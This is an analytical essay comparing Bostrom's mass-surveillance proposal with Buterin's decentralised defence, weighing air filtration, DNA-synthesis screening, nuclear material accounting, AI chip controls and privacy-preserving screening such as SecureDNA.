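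These figures assume that each release has a separate chance of failing. In practice, a pathogen that beat the defences once would probably beat them again, and other attackers could copy it.

Defence can also help by reducing the harm from attacks that succeed. By Bostrom's rough arithmetic, cutting the deaths from each attack by 99 per cent would remove between a third and two-thirds of the risk of devastation. Police would have to stop 99 per cent of attackers to have the same effect, which few forces could do.

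### Mountains and steppes

Buterin also thinks that people stay free more easily where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. It gives its cantons a great deal of power and decides major questions by referendum. Another example is Zomia, a highland region of Asia where some societies lived without a state. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people there had to conquer or be conquered, which encouraged harsh government.

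According to *d/acc*, where attack is easy, people are likely to fight until the strongest side rules everyone, or to accept a protector who then never gives up power. Hobbes saw a similar danger and concluded that people need a sovereign. Buterin would rather remove the danger, so that people have less need for a sovereign's protection.

Buterin's examples are suggestive, but he chose them to fit his argument. North Korea is mountainous too, and the sea protected Britain's liberties at home but not the people its navy helped to conquer. Buterin himself gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit.

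A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the Alps helped keep out foreign armies but can't protect the Swiss from one another. Somebody with an easily made bomb might already live in Zurich, so technology would have to provide that protection.

### Buterin's reply to the freedom tag

Buterin presents Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme case of seeking defence without caring whether it is decentralised or democratic. He argues that the centre is often the source of the danger, and cites COVID-19 as evidence. Research that several governments funded may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

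The first of these examples is uncertain, as he acknowledges with "may". The second is more useful because it shows how an honest mistake at the centre can mislead everyone who relies on it. A worldwide surveillance system could be similarly wrong about what an attack looks like. But none of the examples shows that a society with a weak centre could stop one person with an extreme weapon.

Buterin's reply mainly challenges premise 6 of the argument, that surveillance would do less harm than the attacks it prevented. To refute premise 3, that no less intrusive measure would work, he needs defences that would stop the attacks.

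His distrust of the centre is a stronger objection to the global part of Bostrom's scheme. In the interview, he pointed out that people might accept their own government taking charge of the world, but would feel differently about a major government picked at random. Every country asked to join a global surveillance system would have that worry.

Buterin also polled his followers on whether they would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine versions of the question. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) sympathises but points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency network are unlikely to favour central control. The polls are therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks.

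### Why he defends privacy

In his April 2025 essay "Why I support privacy", Buterin defends privacy as a protection for freedom, social order and progress. According to BlockTempo, he describes how someone in Chiang Mai secretly photographed him and posted the picture online. He was doing nothing secret, but others can misread or exploit even innocent behaviour once it is public. He thinks everyone needs privacy, because anyone can end up in a minority.

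His argument about order uses the secret ballot as an example. If voters could prove how they had voted, other people could bribe or threaten them, and the result would no longer reflect what they wanted. Freedom tags would cause this problem unless the state reliably switched off the cameras in every polling booth.

*d/acc* explains that progress depends on privacy because much of biotechnology needs people to share information, and many will do so only if they are confident about how others will use it. People would need the same confidence in a network of air sensors that tracked a disease, and *d/acc* proposes using cryptography to keep the readings anonymous.

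Buterin's essay also connects privacy with the distribution of power. According to ForkLog, he thinks control of information brings power, so central control of data threatens freedom. He rejects the idea that more transparency is always better, partly because it assumes that the world's political leaders are "generally well-intentioned and sane" (quoted in Digital Money Box, *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin*). Bostrom's standby system would require a similar assumption about every future government that inherited it.

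Privacy also protects people planning attacks. Nakamoto Institute's *The Case for Privacy* replies that an impenetrable shield would be useful to a bank robber but even more useful to the bank teller, so robbery would be harder if everybody had one. The analogy holds for crimes in which the attacker needs to know something about the victim, such as blackmail or identity theft. It doesn't hold for an attack with a contagious disease, because the attacker needs secrecy only until the release and the victims' privacy doesn't protect them.

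*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* takes the more moderate position that democracies need both privacy and a state that can see some of what its citizens do, and it warns that information technology is upsetting this balance. Institutions had time to correct for earlier increases in what states could see, but the new increases come too quickly, and agencies can avoid some of the corrections by buying data from companies. This argument supports Buterin's fear of concentrated information, but it doesn't imply that the state should know as little as possible.

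His later essay "Balance of power" creates a difficulty for d/acc. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* describes his worry that governments, businesses and mass movements are all growing stronger at once. One of his remedies is to make powerful organisations share their technology. That could weaken a monopoly, but sharing an AI model that could coach somebody through making a pathogen would also increase the number of capable attackers. Applying the remedy safely would therefore require somebody with the authority to decide which technologies were too dangerous to share.

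### Would it stop an epidemic?

Biology is the most important test because, of today's technologies, it is the most likely to produce a Type-1 vulnerability. *d/acc* describes an imagined outbreak in 2042 of a new virus that, in earlier decades, might have been five times as bad as COVID-19. In this scenario, most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak is over in two months without compulsion.

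A simple calculation shows what this would require. An outbreak dies out if its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, stays below 1. Suppose the number starts at 6 and cleaner air cuts transmission by 60 per cent, bringing it down to 2.4. Suppose also that someone who takes precautions is 80 per cent less likely to catch the infection and 80 per cent less likely to pass it on.

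The result depends on what "60 per cent" means. If everyone takes precautions 60 per cent of the time, the average person's chances of catching the infection and of passing it on each fall to 52 per cent of what they were. The reproduction number becomes 2.4 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.65, and the outbreak dies out.

If the same 60 per cent of people always take precautions and the rest never do, the reproduction number falls only to about 1.02. The careless 40 per cent can almost sustain the outbreak by themselves, because each infected member of that group infects an average of 0.96 others in it. About 61 per cent of people would have to be careful to bring the reproduction number below 1.

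| Starting number | After air cleaning | Everyone careful 60% of the time | Same 60% always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 18 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The second row uses the "super plague" that Buterin discussed in the interview, which has a reproduction number of 18 and kills 45 per cent of the people it infects. He thought filtering might halve the reproduction number or do better, so a cut of 60 per cent is close to his guess. The measures that stop the milder disease don't stop this one. To stop it, about 90 per cent of people would have to take precautions every time.

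With these defences, if nothing else changed, between two-thirds and just over three-quarters of people would eventually catch the super plague, and 30 to 35 per cent of humanity would die. Without them, nearly everyone would catch it and about 45 per cent would die. The defences would save more than 800 million lives, but the death toll would still be at least double Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

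The delay might matter more. If each round of infection took a week, 100 cases could become 100 million in about five weeks without any defences. With them, it would take 12 to 21 weeks. Buterin hopes that people around the world could have a vaccine or another preventive treatment within a month of an outbreak starting. If he is right, clean air would give them time to use it. But the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year, and at that speed the super plague would have run its course before a vaccine arrived.

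People might also be far more careful than in the example if they knew that nearly half of those infected would die. Buterin thinks everyone would have agreed to close everything down if COVID-19 had been that deadly. That seems plausible once people know the danger, but his super plague also has a long incubation period, so it could spread widely before anyone knew.

He would look for signs of the pathogen in wastewater and in social media posts by people who felt ill. Wastewater tests work best if the attacker has only modified a familiar virus, since the tests already target its genetic sequence. A wholly unfamiliar pathogen would be harder to find, which is a good reason to start with protections that don't depend on recognising the disease. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* recommends better protective equipment, air filters and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet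 light that can disinfect air.

Unlike surveillance, such protections still work if some people refuse to join, an advantage Buterin could make more of. If one country had no air filters, a disease would spread faster there, but filters would still slow it in every other country, so no global authority would have to force the last country to take part.

### What if nothing can stop the weapon?

Nielsen admires d/acc but wrote that it needs "some creative extension" before he could embrace it. Societies usually notice the harm from a dangerous technology and respond to it, as they did with acid rain and the ozone hole. D/acc would strengthen that response. But he fears there may be recipes for ruin that are "inherently ungovernable except through ignorance". For these, the only sensible policy he can see is to avoid discovering them, and d/acc provides no way to do that.

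Buterin's optimism depends partly on the chance to learn from mistakes. He writes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as happened with London's smog. This pattern fits pollution, but a society can't count on it if the first mistake might destroy the people who would have fixed it.

A defender of d/acc could reply that some protections work even against threats that nobody has imagined. Air filters, for example, can remove a virus that nobody has identified. The reply succeeds only if the unknown weapon resembles a known one in some important way, such as by travelling through the air, since filters would do nothing against an unknown kind of bomb.

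Ignorance is also hard to maintain as a policy, since secrecy can't prevent rediscovery. Nielsen's objection applies to surveillance as well as to d/acc, because a surveillance system would have trouble recognising preparations for a weapon its designers had never imagined.

Bostrom suggests that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even in mature technologies. If it does, speeding up defence would help only for a while. Nobody knows whether destruction would keep that advantage, and the answer may differ from one field to another.

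Computer security looks relatively hopeful. In the interview, Buterin imagined AI tools that could find every flaw in a program. Attackers would have them too, but developers could run them before releasing the software, so eventually there might be no flaws left to exploit. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that people can't rewrite human biology when an attacker finds a weakness in it. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* makes a similar distinction between software, which defenders could make prohibitively hard to hack, and physical objects, which nobody can make perfectly secure.

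Epidemics fall in between. Defenders can't change the human body much, but they can stop an epidemic without blocking every infection if they keep the reproduction number below 1, so a modest improvement can make the difference between a small outbreak and a pandemic.

Bombs offer no such opportunity. Buterin's main answer to nuclear war is to help the survivors, since he expects most of the deaths to come from broken supply chains. Local solar power, independent food production and satellite internet could reduce those deaths. These measures could matter a great deal if 80 attackers each destroyed a large city, because the direct deaths would be well below Bostrom's threshold and any further deaths would depend on what happened afterwards. They would matter much less if thousands of people had the bomb. Buterin accepts that defensive solutions "don't work in all domains" and says he doesn't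 want a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

For the long run, he suggests uploading human minds to computers and keeping backups, which would let a person survive the destruction of a city. This is far too speculative to count as a defence against a weapon that someone might discover in the next few decades.

Some defences could even help attackers. Buterin would like nearly every village to have a machine that can print vaccines. A machine flexible enough to make a vaccine against any new virus might also make something harmful, so its owners would have to restrict what it could produce. Nielsen warns that it is surprisingly difficult to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones, because most can serve either purpose. Many countries with nuclear weapons, for example, have described them as defensive.

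### Who would pay, and is there enough time?

Most of the benefit of a safer building or a faster vaccine goes to people who didn't pay for it, so companies invest too little in either. Nielsen gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes supplying enough safety to match increasingly powerful technology as part of the central problem of the century.

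Buterin said in the interview that many useful biological defences would need at most about $5 billion of government money and no authoritarianism. That is less than half of 1 per cent of the Panopticon's yearly cost, using Bostrom's figure. The $5 billion might pay for research and early projects, but it comes to about 60 cents per person worldwide, which wouldn't buy a filter for every room. If clean air cost $50 per person per year, the worldwide bill would be about $410 billion, just over a third of the Panopticon's.

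*d/acc* proposes new ways to raise and distribute such money. In one of them, a jury compares small sets of projects, and competing AI models extend its judgements to the rest. Buterin admits that an earlier scheme, which rewarded projects with many small donors, tended to become a popularity contest. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals, laboratories and computer companies a reason to pay for their own security.

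The objection Buterin found most compelling was about speed. Critics told him that his programme would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. Nobody could rebuild the world's ventilation in that time. The objection also applies to biology, because the skill needed to make some weapons already seems to be falling, while Buterin set his success story in 2042.

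Faster AI could also speed up defence by helping researchers design vaccines and find flaws in software. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But even a perfectly designed air filter protects nobody until someone installs it, and AI has so far helped more with research than with building work.

In response, Buterin conceded that the world may need to slow AI as well as build better defences. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, supply or develop dangerous AI. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, perhaps through a pause built into AI chips. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

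This is a significant concession for someone who distrusts central authority. In the 2024 interview he had warned that people would try to seize any global system strong enough to pause AI and use it for other purposes. He tries to reduce that danger by applying the pause only to industrial hardware and to everyone equally, but some authority would still have to operate it. D/acc therefore accepts a little central control over hardware to avoid much broader control over people.

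### When would defence be enough?

Decentralised defence can replace universal surveillance only if an attack has to pass through something that defenders can protect. An airborne virus has to cross a room, and a cyberattack needs a flaw in somebody's software. The protection has to be in place before the attack, unless people can make and distribute it faster than the harm spreads. It also has to work against variations of the attack that nobody has seen, and civilisation has to be able to recover from the attacks that get through.

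A milder engineered disease might meet these conditions within a few decades if governments paid for clean air and faster vaccines. The super plague would meet them only with much better filters, nearly universal precautions or a vaccine within weeks. A bomb that anyone could build would not meet them.

Camera surveillance could detect the assembly of Bostrom's bomb more easily than a biological attack that looked like ordinary laboratory work. Defence is therefore most promising where surveillance would probably work worst. This greatly weakens the case for the Panopticon as protection against pathogens, the nearest real danger, but not the case for it in "easy nukes".

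## Can control of materials and computing power replace the monitoring of people?

Air filters and vaccines can't protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Governments have kept the bomb away from terrorists by guarding and counting plutonium and highly enriched uranium instead.

Plutonium is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that a dangerous project needs and that few suppliers control. Scarcity prevents people from quietly collecting enough of it from ordinary shops, and having few suppliers means governments have few plants or companies to regulate. Inspectors can also detect a good chokepoint, or at least the work of producing it, and an attacker can't easily use something else instead. The ingredients of Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb have almost none of these properties, because they are available everywhere.

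| Property | Fissile material | Made-to-order DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | For every nuclear weapon | For some biological projects | For training leading models, much less for using them |
| Scarce | Very | No | The best ones are |
| Detectable | Yes, and so are most plants that make it | Mainly when someone orders it | In large data centres, but not in a single server |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No, and laboratories can own the machines | Yes |
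| Hard to substitute | Yes | Partly | Less so every year |

### Counting plutonium

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency aims to detect within about a month if a state has diverted that much material in a form it could quickly turn into a weapon.

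The basic method of nuclear safeguards is bookkeeping. A plant's operator starts with the amount of nuclear material at the last count, adds deliveries, and subtracts shipments and known losses. The result should match what is in the building, and any gap is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors check the books and measure a random sample of the containers. They also fit seals and cameras to material that nobody is supposed to move, and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

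Random checks can reveal a large theft even when inspectors open only a small share of the containers. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and inspectors open 20 at random. If a thief has emptied one container, the inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If the thief had to empty ten to get enough material for a bomb, the inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

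Bookkeeping works less well in very large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely more on the seals and cameras.

The IAEA's inspections are meant to catch governments, while each country's own guards are responsible for stopping thieves. The agency inspects only a small part of the world's fissile material. Countries hold more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in states with nuclear weapons, and a bomb requires only a minute share of that. The control works because few organisations have the material and they guard it heavily, but it has sometimes come close to failing. In December 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of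 a significant quantity.

The knowledge needed to build a nuclear bomb has been much easier to get than the material. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a bomb from published sources. Within three years they had a design that experts thought would work. The material is the bottleneck, and Nielsen credits the "cartel of nuclear countries" with controlling it fairly well. Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, but it never came close to having a bomb.

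This is good evidence that a chokepoint can hold for a long time against small groups, though few have tried hard to break it. The control has been less successful against states. North Korea built its own plants, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several governments. If laser enrichment or some other method made enrichment plants small and cheap, private groups might be able to build them too.

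### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists rarely need to make DNA themselves because they can send a sequence to a company, which assembles the molecule and mails it to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard this step, where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, as the key point for intercepting misuse. DNA synthesis is a much weaker chokepoint than plutonium because DNA is cheap, many companies sell it, and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

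The danger has been public knowledge for over twenty years. In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had made live poliovirus without using an existing virus. Four years later, a Guardian journalist invented a company and ordered a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies responded by developing voluntary checks, partly to head off badly designed laws.

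Companies that sell DNA screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert reviews any worrying match. The company also checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The customer check matters because vaccine researchers often need the same sequences as an attacker. But expert review costs money, and as Epstein and colleagues note, falling DNA prices left companies with little margin to pay for it. Companies that screen carefully therefore have higher costs than competitors that don't.

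The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and place fake orders. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

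It doesn't apply to private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everybody, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a lone attacker, who probably won't have a federal grant. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market, and NTI reports that major American suppliers support such legislation. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for it too in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

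Other countries have weaker rules. The United Kingdom's guidance for suppliers and customers, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU screen its orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt the international technical standard, ISO 20688-2. As a result, the scrutiny an order gets can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*.

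American rules could still have a wide effect. Customers in the United States buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers who want their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. China has no national screening policy, but BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen orders.

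Benchtop synthesisers weaken the control because they let a laboratory print DNA without ordering it from anyone. Bostrom suggested the opposite, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA for everybody else. The new American policy tries to restore control by allowing new machines to print only what an approved screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall worries about the many machines that laboratories already own, which manufacturers may buy back but don't have to. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals.

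*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes screening targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, a plotter who picked a supplier at random would fail to get the DNA 72 per cent of the time. By Bostrom's arithmetic, which measures attackers in powers of ten, that would cut the risk of devastation by only about 9 to 18 per cent.

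The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Plotters might look for careless suppliers, so another target is to keep outsiders from identifying those suppliers. But a refused order can bring an investigation, and some plotters would give up rather than risk one. An attacker also has to do more than get the DNA.

### Counting chips

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in data centres that used as much electricity as a town. Such buildings are hard to hide, and governments can count and withhold chips, which they can hardly do with ideas. The supply chain was also extremely narrow. Nvidia designed most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured nearly all of the most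 advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

If limited access to chips meant that only a few organisations could train dangerous models, governments could supervise those organisations and leave everyone else alone.

So far the United States has used its control over chips mainly to slow China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill. Congress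 had not yet passed them.

The existing controls have gaps. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes a federal investigation into whether somebody illegally rerouted chips, and new restrictions on seven Asian companies. It also reports that the government itself approved huge sales to Chinese companies. The strictness of a chokepoint depends on the officials who decide what to let through, and they may care more about trade.

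The Chip Security Act, another of the bills, is meant to prevent smuggling. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips American companies export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting the buildings, having companies attest to where their chips are, or making the chips signal their location.

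One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away, so it isn't in Beijing. A secret key inside the chip can prove that the right chip answered. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it.

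In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, and that Commerce could choose a different method and require none. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors often give little or no notice to prevent this kind of evasion. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording she quotes is consistent with her reading.

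Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is. Someone in another country could rent it over the internet, and the authorities would have to ask the chip's owner who was using it and for what.

### How quickly would compute controls wear out?

A kilogram of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1945, but a chip becomes more useful as programmers learn to train models with less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how the cost of training a model that costs $100 million today would fall if the trend continued and chip prices stayed the same.

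| Time from now | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $30 million | $12.5 million | $3.6 million |
| 4 years | $9.3 million | $1.6 million | $130,000 |
| 6 years | $2.8 million | $200,000 | $4,600 |

The range is too wide to rely on any one figure, but even at the slowest rate, the model would be within reach of a small company in six years. At the middle rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 150 in four years. Cheaper chips would put the model within reach sooner.

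California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to AI models that cost over $100 million to train. *d/acc* points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained V3, a state-of-the-art model, for only $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. That figure excludes the research done before the final training run, so the whole project cost more, but someone who copied the published method could skip much of that research.

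A government could keep lowering its computing-power threshold, but the rule would then apply to more and more universities and ordinary businesses, and eventually to people with a good computer at home, at which point controlling chips would require monitoring people.

The leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, so chip controls might keep them ahead for a long time. That helps a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival. It helps much less against weapons, because a model that can guide somebody through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether or not a better one exists.

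Downloadable models shorten the delay further, since one organisation's training run can supply everybody. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, but anyone can download the model and run it on a single server with eight H200 chips, and nobody can recall the copies. Nielsen quotes Kevin Esvelt's group, which concluded that releasing more capable models in future "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents", however good their safeguards. Chip controls can affect who can train such a model, but preventing its owner from publishing it would require a separate rule.

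However, *d/acc* notes that newer models shift some of the demand for computing power from training to use, because they do more computing before they answer. Anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would still need a data centre that inspectors could find. But an attacker who wanted advice about one project might need only one copy.

### What a pause could buy

Buterin's emergency plan to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent relies on this chokepoint. In one version, large AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not switch off only one company's or country's chips. The signatories would not need to know who owned the chips or what the owners were doing.

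If the computing needed halves every eight months, better algorithms would take about 27 months to make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power and about 53 months to make up for a 99 per cent cut. It would probably take longer in practice, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. A pause of a year or two therefore seems achievable if nearly all large chips have the lock and nobody finds a way to remove it. Existing chips don't have it, so governments would need to act years before the emergency.

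The scheme also shows how a chokepoint concentrates power. Because every chip needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove that veto but make it easier to keep the chips running when they ought to stop.

### Who controls the suppliers, and who watches the customers?

A government that can deny an input to terrorists can also deny it to a rival or a critic. China has denounced the American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an interest in saying so, but any country that depends on foreign chips has reason to worry about being cut off. Strict controls also give these countries a reason to build their own factories, and if enough of them did, the chokepoint that the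 controls depend on would disappear.

The suppliers gain power as well. Mehta and Hopkins warn that DNA-screening rules could entrench large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small companies could buy their checks from others. But a supplier that every customer had to use could still raise prices or turn people away without explaining why.

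Controlling materials can also turn into monitoring people. DNA suppliers have to identify their customers, keep the records for years and report some customers to the authorities, including the FBI. These records could reveal a company's unannounced drug or a scientist's unpublished idea, although cryptography could hide the sequences from the people who screen them. Mill wanted a similar register for buyers of poison. Such a register worries liberals less than a camera because it records only purchases.

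Keeping records of synthetic DNA purchases also covers far fewer people than monitoring everyone. Sotos found about 180,000 authors with repeated publications on genetic techniques. If ten times as many people order synthetic DNA, the records would cover 1.8 million customers, or about one person in 4,400. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people would flag 1,800 innocent customers, compared with 8 million people if it were applied to the whole world. Investigators could look into 1,800 cases properly, and would have a specific purchase to ask about. The advantage would shrink if officials combined the purchase records with travel, phone and bank data, as states have done with other records that people gave them for another purpose.

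### A replacement, or only a delay?

Control of materials has done for nuclear weapons what the Panopticon is supposed to do, with far less intrusion, for about eighty years. It could continue to do so as long as fissile material remains hard to make. The other two chokepoints can't replace surveillance in the same way. DNA screening would stop some attackers and help police find others, but there are too many suppliers and machines for it to stop nearly all attackers. Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous AI model by perhaps a few years, or by much less if its developer publishes it.

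A delay is valuable if people use it. Five years would be enough to install a lot of air filters, replace old benchtop machines and find out whether vaccines can arrive in weeks. Governments could also learn how dangerous the new models are before deciding how much monitoring the danger justifies. If governments did nothing in those years, they would face the same choice afterwards, with more people able to carry out an attack.

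## Can monitoring be confined to the dangerous activity?

A bomb-sniffing dog lets airport police find out whether a suitcase contains explosives without opening it. The freedom tag would instead record a person's whole day to find out whether they were building a weapon. If police could check for pathogens and bombs as narrowly as the dog checks luggage, they wouldn't have to listen to anyone's conversations.

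*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the dog as an example of structured transparency, which means designing an information flow so that a chosen party learns only one agreed fact. The secret ballot, a much older example, lets everybody learn the result without learning how their neighbours voted.

Monitoring is usually hard to confine to the dangerous activity. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. The bundling problem is that one fact tends to come with others. A customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. A trusted overseer could prevent misuse, but then somebody has to watch the overseer, which is the recursive oversight problem. Bostrom's Panopticon has all three problems, and he addresses the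 last by having supervisors and AI programs watch the freedom officers.

### Five requirements and the tools for meeting them

Structured transparency has five components, which Trask and colleagues illustrate with a letter:

- **Input privacy** means that people can process information without seeing it. An envelope lets the post office deliver a letter that its staff can't read.
- **Output privacy** means that the recipient can't work backwards from the result to facts the sender wanted to keep private. The writer of a letter achieves this by leaving out anything that would give those facts away.
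- **Input verification** lets the recipient check where the information came from, as a signature does.
- **Output verification** lets the recipient check that nobody has tampered with the information or processed it wrongly. A wax seal does this for a letter.
- **Flow governance** settles who can change the arrangement. The sender might ship the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open, or a bank might require two people's keys to open a deposit box.

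Privacy and verification normally conflict. A tax auditor, for example, has to read the accounts to check them. Cryptography can reduce the conflict. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a customer could prove she was over 18 without giving her date of birth. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, and only the holder of the key can read the answer. Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a joint result from data they keep to themselves, so colleagues could work out their average salary without disclosing their own.

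The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random error to statistics so that nobody can learn much from them about any one person.

### Screening DNA without reading it

Screening DNA orders can expose customers' trade secrets, and a public list of dangerous sequences would show attackers what the companies look for. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began operating in late 2022, is meant to keep both the orders and the list secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

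1. Software at the DNA company divides the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key servers. They scramble it with a secret key and send it back, and the software removes the disguise. What remains is a "hash", a kind of fingerprint that nobody can turn back into DNA without the key.
3. The software sends the hashes to a database, which holds hashes of dangerous sequences scrambled with the same key.
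4. The database returns any matches, along with a dated certificate of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list. If there is a match, the company can refuse the order.

The secret key is necessary because the pieces are so short. Without it, somebody could hash a huge number of possible sequences and use the results to decode the list. The key servers also limit the number of requests to prevent the same attack.

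| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA company | The order, and which parts match | The rest of the list |
| Operators of the key servers | That somebody is screening an order | The order, its hashes and the list |
| Operator of the database | The order's length, its hashes and any matches | The DNA sequences, in the order and on the list |

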